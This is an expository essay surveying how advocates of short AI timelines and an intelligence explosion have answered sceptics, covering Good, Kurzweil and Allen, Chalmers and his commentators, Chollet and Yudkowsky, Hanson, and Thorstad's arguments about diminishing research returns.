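# How advocates of short AI timelines and an intelligence explosion have answered their sceptics

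## The claims in dispute and what counts as an answer

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, and progress keeps getting faster. The British statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. The idea stayed on the margins of computer science for decades, and Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted it. But in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, even a critic, Hendrik Luuk (2026), called it foundational to discussion of AI safety.

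Advocates argue that advanced AI is near, or that an intelligence explosion is likely or at least possible. The word "advocate" refers only to what they expect, since many of them dread the prospect. Sceptics doubt one or more of these claims.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Neither term is precisely defined, and two people who give different dates for AGI may only disagree about what would qualify. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated milestone, and it is most useful as a probability distribution over years. Older timelines are less precise. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave the name "singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and wrote that he would be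 surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, but he gave no probabilities.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that would start this process. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he more or less accepts a description of seed AI as a single program that is slightly better than people at general problem-solving and begins to design its successors. More recent advocates tend to picture a very large workforce of AI systems doing the research.

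Self-improvement of this sort need not lead to an explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example in which the first automated researchers double the performance of the next generation, that generation manages only a factor of 1.5, and the gains keep shrinking until the burst of progress ends. An explosion requires progress to keep accelerating for a sustained period, though the Forethought researchers accept that it would eventually level off.

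### Good's argument

The reasoning takes up a few sentences of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Vinge later reprinted. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The rest of the argument follows.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines far better than any person can.
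3. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in their turn. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need to make, so long as it is "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

The definition implies that such a machine would be a better designer than any human, but not that it could build something better than itself, which might be too hard even for the best designer in history. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" come, and he did not argue the point further in this passage.

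Good's argument does not include a date. He separately judged it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, though he expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

People who argue about an intelligence explosion may be arguing about any of four things:

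- whether it is possible, meaning that nothing in physics or in the nature of research rules it out;
- whether it is likely to happen at some time;
- whether it is near, meaning that if it happens at all it will happen within years or a few decades;
- whether its effects on the world would be fast, so that industry, science and government change within years and not generations.

In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), similarly sorted objections by whether they concerned the plausibility of an explosion, its likelihood within 150 years or its impact. Other writers move from one claim to another within a sentence. Vinge, for example, argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an advantage that a ban only hands it to somebody else. This argument about competition is his only support for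 moving from "possible" to "certain".

The first dispute is over whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The engineer Jeff Hawkins, quoted by lukeprog, said that a runaway growth of machine intelligence "will never happen", because intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which take time. Yet Hawkins talks as if people will build intelligent machines, and even if he is right about runaway growth, those machines may be close and their effects may be fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a conservative scenario with no self-improvement loop and no further growth in the size of training runs. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort. In a simple model, this produces more than three hundred years of technological progress at today's rate, before any allowance for slow physical experiments.

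Superintelligence could be possible but unlikely. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes Kurzweil's "steady march of progress". He sees a history of fragile victories over malice, stupidity and greed, and worries that this time people may leave no survivors to start again. If a civilisation destroyed itself before building superintelligence, that would not be evidence about whether superintelligence was possible or how quickly it would have changed things.

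Good was wrong about how near an ultraintelligent machine was, since the twentieth century ended without one. That error doesn't make any numbered step of his argument stronger or weaker.

Luuk's objection concerns the effects of superintelligence. He assumes a superintelligent agent exists and argues that it would still have to test its ideas against the physical world, at a speed that no amount of intelligence can raise. In his simulation, a searcher that always picked the most productive available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when each test was slow, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster. The gap mostly reflects the fixed time per test that Luuk assumed, so the simulation illustrates his argument more than it supports it. He also grants that the limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work. His objection doesn't bear on whether superintelligence is possible,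 how likely it is or when it would arrive.

### The two sides

The advocates include Good, Yudkowsky, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and the philosophers David Chalmers, who restated Good's argument in explicit premises, and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). In the 2020s, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and the research group Forethought have also made the case. The sceptics have less in common. Some are philosophers who question whether intelligence would keep growing, some are economists who ask what else would hold research back, and others are machine-learning researchers, such as François Chollet, and forecasters who distrust the predicted dates.

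People move between the sides, and quite a few are on both at once, so the labels "advocate" and "sceptic" only mean much once it is clear which claim is at issue. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to transform the world, but he argues against a sudden jump in the debate that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. The LessWrong Wiki's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion* lists the economist Robin Hanson among the critics, although he thinks people will eventually be able to run human minds as software. The same page notes that one critic of MIRI's warnings counted Bostrom as a fellow sceptic.

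### Four ways to answer a sceptic

An advocate can dispute a sceptic's evidence. When Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, doubted that machines would match humans at handling objects, lukeprog replied that robotics was making strong progress. Such replies are valuable because readers can check them.

An advocate can also accept the evidence and dispute what follows from it. Yudkowsky does this openly in his answer to Chollet. He writes that even if an explosion is impossible, nobody should accept an invalid argument for that conclusion, and MIRI's page is not meant to make the whole case for an explosion. Such an answer can completely succeed in rebutting the sceptic's argument and still leave the question as open as it was before.

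A third response is to weaken one's own claim. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Sixty years later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance that AI-driven software research would produce accelerating progress at roughly even. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, but it concedes something to the sceptics, and a reader should notice when an advocate defends it and then goes back to using the stronger one.

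Finally, the advocate can shift the burden of proof to the sceptic. For example, lukeprog replies only "Not true" to the objection that an explosion, if possible, would have happened already. Whether this is fair depends on what the sceptic claimed. A commenter on the same post, antigonus, distinguishes criticisms meant to show that an explosion is unlikely from criticisms that only undermine the arguments for it. A sceptic who says an explosion cannot happen should give a reason, but one who says only that the advocate's evidence is thin has much less to prove. Asking that sceptic to prove a negative does not answer the criticism.

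### Allen and Kurzweil, 2011

All four appear in one short exchange. In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. The article disputed Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity around 2045, which rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. His 2001 essay of that name argues that technological change has always been at least exponential, because each generation of methods speeds up the development of the next.

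The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints long passages from both sides. Allen and Greaves accept that a singularity "might one day occur" but dispute the date. They argue that the law of accelerating returns is an extrapolation that could stop holding, not a physical law. They also say that superhuman machines need smarter software as well as faster hardware, and that writing this software first requires a science of human cognition, which has barely begun.

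They also think it will get harder as it goes. They call this the "complexity brake" in a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and environment have refined each circuit in a brain individually, and closer study keeps revealing more variation. Scanning the brain would not solve this problem, they argue. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compare a scan to a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy, which would not by itself let anyone simulate flight.

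Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days, and he began with the burden of proof. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, remarks that Allen appears not to have read his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the fuller extract in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he adds that he wrote the book to answer just these criticisms. He may have, but saying so gives readers no way to judge whether the answers are any good. He had a habit of replying this way, and had said much the same of a reviewer in a letter to Commentary. The New Atlantis (2009) complained in its coverage of a conference on the singularity that he dealt with common misconceptions and left the smartest critics alone.

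Kurzweil agrees that his law is not a physical one but disputes what this implies for extrapolation. He points out that the molecules of a gas move unpredictably while the gas as a whole behaves very predictably, and he likens technology projects to the molecules. The comparison shows that unpredictable parts can make a predictable whole, but not that technology is such a case. Physicists have a worked-out theory of why gases behave as they do, and there is nothing comparable for inventions. Kurzweil adds that when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking, research pressure produced a successor. This is a fair reply to the objection that trends stop, though the example concerns hardware, and Allen and Greaves were mainly worried about software.

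His attack on their evidence is more substantial. Kurzweil argues that if every structure in the brain were unique, its design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to write down, whereas the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. He concludes that the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must be highly repetitive. This is a strong argument that evolution can have specified only a limited amount of detail. But Allen and Greaves had said that environment shapes the brain as well as evolution, and Kurzweil concedes that learning adds a good deal, though he says AI systems can learn too. A sparse genetic design may also produce a brain that is very hard to understand.

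Kurzweil also seems to retreat. He denies ever proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding it, and agrees that researchers "need to understand in detail" how types of neuron work. Hanson noted this in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*. One commenter there says Kurzweil toned down his earlier brain-scanning rhetoric after listening to critics, while another says his books had always put AI ahead of brain emulation. So he may have weakened his claim or only corrected a misreading of it.

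The reply that has aged best is a single clause in which Kurzweil notes that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Cannon's essay *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) is devoted to a related point, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* likewise thought Allen too fixed on copying human intelligence. Allen and Greaves had considered building AI without copying or understanding the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), which lays out their essay as numbered premises, finds three routes to the software in it: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the last was also unlikely by 2045, because AI research was not speeding up and the complexity brake applied there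 too.

The later record on that route favours Kurzweil. Language models were barely coherent in 2019, and by early 2025 the best outscored PhD-level experts on a test of science questions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* traces the gains to more computing power, more efficient algorithms and improvements made after the main training run, and does not list a science of cognition among the causes. But AI Impacts was right to call the matter open in 2015, because Allen and Greaves had described progress as slow and the distance as long without measuring either, which is not enough to work out a date.

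The complexity brake does not depend on their view of the brain. Kling extends it to cancer and macroeconomics, which are difficult because the subjects themselves are intricate. If AI research is similarly intricate, the brake would slow automated researchers too, and would be a reason to think an explosion less likely as well as further off.

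## Whether intelligence can be raised step by step

Good assumed that a machine better at designing things than any person could also design something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to support this assumption, and spelled out each premise so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument went wrong.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers uses "AI" more narrowly than most people do, to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

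1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will soon follow, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will soon follow, absent defeaters.
4. Absent defeaters, then, AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater. A sceptic who thinks machines will be unable to improve on themselves is therefore disputing a premise, and the qualification "absent defeaters" does not answer that objection.

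Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, ought to manage it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle had objected that a perfect imitation of a mind might still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence on behaviour alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside it.

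The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, since engineers can improve the algorithm or extend the training. Progress in language models has so far supported his view.

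In the third premise, which introduces the explosion, Chalmers supposes that each system can create a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least some fixed amount, δ. If δ is a ratio and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it began.

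Chalmers's argument depends heavily on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supports it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, suggesting that a modest difference between the two led to a large difference in what they designed, a computer as against nothing of importance. This comparison concerns how useful the designs were, and doesn't show that a cleverer designer produces a proportionately cleverer mind. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, judges that Chalmers's defence fails to overcome the case for scepticism.

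### Whether the idea is well defined

The argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that systems can have more or less intelligence. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in 2009, complained in a post republished by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers refused to define even "AI". Chalmers's paper does contain definitions, but they rely on a scale of intelligence, and he admits that the choice of scale matters. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, perhaps a logarithmic one.

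He therefore restates the argument without using the concept of intelligence. Let G be some ability that can be compared between systems, such as programming, and let H be an ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. Suppose that people can create a system with δ times as much G as they have, where δ is greater than one, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. Then the nth system in the series can have at least δⁿ times the human level of G. If enough G also brings more H, H will rise with it.

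This answers the complaint that an intelligence explosion is too vague to be possible, because nobody doubts that one system can program better than another. A sceptic can still deny that other abilities will improve along with programming. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman performance in others. Psychologists find that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and they call the common factor *g*. But as *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* points out, *g* reflects only a correlation among human abilities, and there may be no such correlation among machines. Chalmers himself calls the question open. If the correlation is weak, AI could become much better at programming while its political judgement barely improved. That explosion would be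 narrower than the one Good had in mind, but still significant.

### Chalmers and his commentators

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers sorted the 26 commentaries that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* had published on his paper. By his rough count, four authors or pairs of authors wholeheartedly expected a singularity, eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholehearted sceptics. Only about twelve articles dealt mainly with whether a singularity, or AI, would happen at all. Others were about consciousness, personal identity or how to handle a singularity if one came. Chalmers thought only three of the wholehearted sceptics had engaged with his arguments in detail.

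Several sceptics said that AI would leave out something essential. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield named understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that engineers can add these things, for instance by giving an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to live among. This answers the claim that AI is impossible, but adding these things may make AI take much longer to build. The delay is less of a problem for Chalmers because he allowed centuries for the work.

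Selmer Bringsjord makes a more technical argument that an ordinary computer can never create a system that computes what no ordinary computer can, and so can never reach AI++. Chalmers answers that the abilities of a mouse and of Einstein may both fall within the range of what an ordinary computer could do. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that human abilities are near the top of that range.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed hardest on the mathematics. In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012), he argued, among other things, that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replies that his definitions rule this out, because they require each step to be at least δ. This answers the logical objection, but somebody still has to show that real systems can keep taking steps of that size.

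McDermott (2012) also informally stated a theorem that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different, in which case no fast method solves every case of the hardest NP problems.

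Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who were then defending the idea of an intelligence explosion, accepted that P probably doesn't equal NP but objected to McDermott's definition. He required each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, all the solvable problems of a given size in one of these very hard classes, with the size growing at each step. They argued that an intelligence explosion requires only that programs far outperform people, who can't solve all such problems either. A delivery firm that wants shorter routes, for example, can do very well with software that never guarantees the shortest. Muehlhauser reported that he sent McDermott this rebuttal and that McDermott agreed with it. McDermott had also complained that Chalmers hadn't shown that any method was extendible enough. Chalmers answers that he needs only the limited extension from AI to AI+, after which he expects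 cleverer systems to find new methods.

Chalmers demoted the argument from evolution to a secondary role after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if this almost never happens. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Chalmers also admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and argued only that it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the limit.

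Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The best challenge to it came from a teacher in the audience at a talk in Berkeley, who described a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching. Since training teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" should follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would eventually stop the process. An advocate can correctly reply that AI has no such fixed brain, but this removes only one reason for expecting the gains to shrink.

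### Chollet's essay and the "no free lunch" theorem

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's reply.

Chollet says that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, humans and octopuses are each good at being what they are. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems.

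Three coin tosses show why the theorem is true. Suppose that all eight possible sequences are equally likely, and that someone has to guess each toss in turn. After two heads, the third toss may be a head or a tail, so either guess is right in one sequence and wrong in the other. Likewise, at every other toss, either guess is right in half of the sequences still possible. Over the eight sequences there are 24 guesses, and any rule gets 12 of them right. If all longer sequences were equally likely too, a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another.

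Yudkowsky accepts the mathematics but denies that anyone lives in such a world. In the real world, the past is a guide to the future, and some methods can use this in a wider range of cases than others. His example is Laplace's rule of succession, which, after M heads and N tails, puts the probability of another head at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is five in six. The rule can learn the bias of any coin, whereas a rule that always gives 73 per cent is right for only one bias. People can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating head, tail, tail, which Laplace's rule can't. Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure too demanding for any real computer, is more general than people and would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. So some methods are more general than others, and the theorem doesn't show that people are the most general.

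The same argument resumed in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called human generality an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that LeCun was confusing "general" with "universal". The essay *Response to Blake Richards* illustrates the distinction by noting that Boston can have nice weather in general without having it every day. LeCun and his co-authors have since developed their view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which calls AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. They may be right about the concept, but LeCun's own evidence is that people are terrible at chess compared with machines.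 If human intelligence is that narrow, machines should have plenty of room to surpass it.

Chollet also offers more concrete evidence. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use eight arms, and he notes that children who grow up in the wild never acquire normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky answers the first point by observing that people learn to drive cars and fly aircraft, though they didn't evolve to do either. On the second, he argues that children have nearly always had human company, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without it. The fact that such a brain never evolved doesn't show that nobody could design one. He grants that any mind needs some experience before it can handle a new problem, but Chollet's examples don't establish whether it needs three days' worth or three decades' worth.

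### Single minds and civilisations

Chollet next argues that civilisation, rather than any individual mind, solves problems, through books, computers and accumulated science. If brains were what counted, he writes, people with extraordinary IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world. He adds that no individual can design an intelligence in one lifetime, because otherwise one of the billions who have lived would have done it. He accepts that civilisation may one day produce a superhuman AI, but says it will be no more able than a person to build something greater than itself.

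The argument from billions of failures would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1900. Yudkowsky gives several answers to the rest of the case. He says people differ very little from one another because they all have the same basic equipment, so the best human is a poor guide to the best possible mind. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, reinvented the game of Go and went on to beat the masters after three days of playing against itself, which no human could have done alone. He also cites a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, as a sign that human brains don't combine very efficiently.

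The examples of Kasparov and AlphaGo Zero are weaker than they look. Kasparov learned his chess from the same civilisation as his opponents. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games at almost no cost, so AlphaGo Zero's whole environment was inside the machine. Chollet claimed that a mind's environment limits it, and that limit hardly matters in a game. Yudkowsky says he sees no sharp distinction between learning Go and learning to do science, and asks why anyone should suppose one. This puts the burden of proof on Chollet, who deserves some of it because he declared an explosion impossible. But an advocate who thinks an explosion likely also needs a positive reason to expect AI to master science as it mastered Go.

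The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who half agrees with Chollet, gave a better answer to his essay in December 2017. Barak agrees that intelligence alone has seldom allowed individuals to change history, and he finds it no more useful to think of computers as a new species than to think of the weather as a god. But he rejects the claim in Chollet's title. He writes that if someone could simulate a larger and faster population of average humans, scientific discovery would speed up. He expects progress to come instead from better tools that help people build better tools. Still, his point is enough to undo Chollet's contrast between the single mind and civilisation, because an AI that runs as a million copies, which share their results and use the same libraries and computers as everyone else, has many of the advantages that Chollet credits to civilisation.

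The point about civilisation still has defenders. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Jennifer Rodger argue that comparing AI with individual intelligence misses something essential about human intelligence. This is a fair objection to claims that AI has overtaken "human intelligence" because it beats individuals at tests, but a much weaker objection to the idea of a large AI workforce.

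### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky has repeatedly said that anyone who argues against superhuman intelligence should explain why the same argument wouldn't prove that humans can't do much better than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies, environments and companions, but even the cleverest have not built rockets.

By his figure, humans and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genetic material. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and evolution had only a few million years to produce the difference. So a fairly modest, unplanned change in brains led to an enormous difference in what the two species can do. This is enough to defeat the general claim that no mind can greatly surpass another because every mind depends on its situation.

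But the difference took a long time to show. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 200,000 years and had no writing for nearly all of that time. Chollet observes that a gifted person 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. The difference between that person and a rocket engineer is almost entirely cultural. Brains matter too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home doesn't learn algebra. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the gap is due to the brain itself and how much to the culture that the brain made possible.

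The reason humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees affects what further gains in intelligence would bring. Better brains may simply think better, in which case a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's would have a similar advantage over us. Or the human brain may have crossed a threshold when it became able to pass on knowledge and build on it. Such a threshold can be crossed only once, and language models start out past it because they learn from the written record of human culture.

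The comparison between chimpanzees and humans also involves no self-improvement loop, because apes did not design humans. Yudkowsky argues from the growth of hominid brains that the returns to a bigger brain were increasing over the last few million years. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and a bigger brain could do that without being proportionately better at designing minds. The comparison is therefore good evidence that minds well above ours are possible, but little evidence for or against Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

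### From "impossible" to "slow"

Even without the impossibility arguments, much of Chollet's essay remains to be answered. He says many systems, including science, armies and investments, already improve themselves, but bottlenecks elsewhere always limit them. He argues that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous fifty years. Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially, so bottlenecks can't always hold growth back. He largely concedes the point about recent science but blames human bureaucracies, without offering evidence. He wouldn't expect them to hamper a single unified AI. Barak, by contrast, thinks science has been accelerating.

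Yudkowsky's guess about bottlenecks is more moderate than his tone. He writes that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would still take time and computing power. That is still much more than one would expect if, as Chollet had said, brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. But it also implies that most of the extra thinking speed would be wasted.

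Chalmers has a fallback argument in case intelligence itself stops rising. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if its thoughts were no deeper than theirs, it would be far more capable than any human institution. Greater speed and numbers could therefore produce much of the gain that Good expected from ever cleverer designs.

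Chollet now holds a view that fits this surprisingly well. In March 2026 he compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which at some point leaves little roundness to add. He said that the smartest people aren't quite at that point, and that machines will have greater speed and far better memory, though people can get some of the same benefits from tools. By July an AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Chollet can attribute such a result to speed and memory, though an advocate can see intelligence in it. If Chollet is right, the proportionality thesis fails not far above the human level, and an explosion would have to come from faster and more numerous researchers.

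## Whether AI research yields less and less

Chalmers's argument required each generation of AI to surpass the last by at least some fixed ratio. Economists ask how much extra work each further advance takes in any kind of research, which is easier to measure. If it takes a great deal more, progress could slow even with an enormous automated workforce. Most of the quantitative argument about an intelligence explosion is about whether progress would slow in this way.

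### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, in posts that MIRI later collected as a book. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which tells investors that it will make tools for improving its own tool-making, use those to make better tools, and carry on until it has outgrown the rest of the economy. He asked whether Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, had tried this in real life. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his own team build better ones. Much of their work became standard on personal computers, but the laboratory never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson concluded that progress usually comes from many small innovations, made in many places and spread by trade and copying, so one team's lead seldom keeps growing for long.

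Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. A mouse and a screen speed up part of the work, but the people using them still think with the same brains. Once research improves the researcher, he expected progress either to level off or rise sharply. A gentler rise would need diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely.

They also disagreed about who would gain. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's later description of the "local" explosion he doubts. In it, a single AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture, and use it to pull rapidly ahead. Hanson does not rule out very fast growth. He thinks the world economy might one day double every month or so. If AI systems at several large companies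 sped up AI research together, he would be right about the small team, but there could still be an intelligence explosion.

Neither man had much data. Five years later Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, named the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI gains when it puts its thinking into improving AI. He discussed what human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs might imply about these returns, and proposed that each side write down its return curve and say which past observations would refute it. He left most of this as an open problem, but the paper gave the two sides something to measure. Before that, they had mostly argued over whether AI was more like a company or an evolving brain.

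### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad makes the sceptics' case most fully. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad begins with how much growth an intelligence explosion would require. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years it would take twenty. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. This growth is hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Thorstad points out that hyperbolic curves can fit the past very well and then fail. A well-known model from 1960 fitted one to world population and predicted that population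 would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad says such claims are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on advocates. That standard is reasonable for Bostrom's figures. Forethought gives roughly even odds that progress will accelerate, and it is less clear that this estimate needs equally strong evidence.

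His next reason, which has mattered most in the later debate, is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones are made. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are deeper and shrewder than the first ones caught. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, because keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, took much more effort.

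Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also run out of easy discoveries, because this depends on the problem and not on who is working on it. He is right about that, and he notes that some models of explosive growth already account for it.

He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Progress also faces physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits apply mainly to hardware, whereas recent advocates mostly hold hardware fixed and ask whether better software alone could produce an explosion.

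Thorstad's last reason is that performance has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

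For chess and Go, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Strength in those games is measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning, and nobody has established which of the two is the better measure of intelligence. Thorstad invites advocates to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially, and says none had done so. At least one candidate now exists, the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that time horizons have doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. Task length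 isn't intelligence either, but it answers the challenge as Thorstad put it.

Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single example, and one that favours the thesis, because Turing worked at the very start of computing, when nobody had yet found the easy ideas. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

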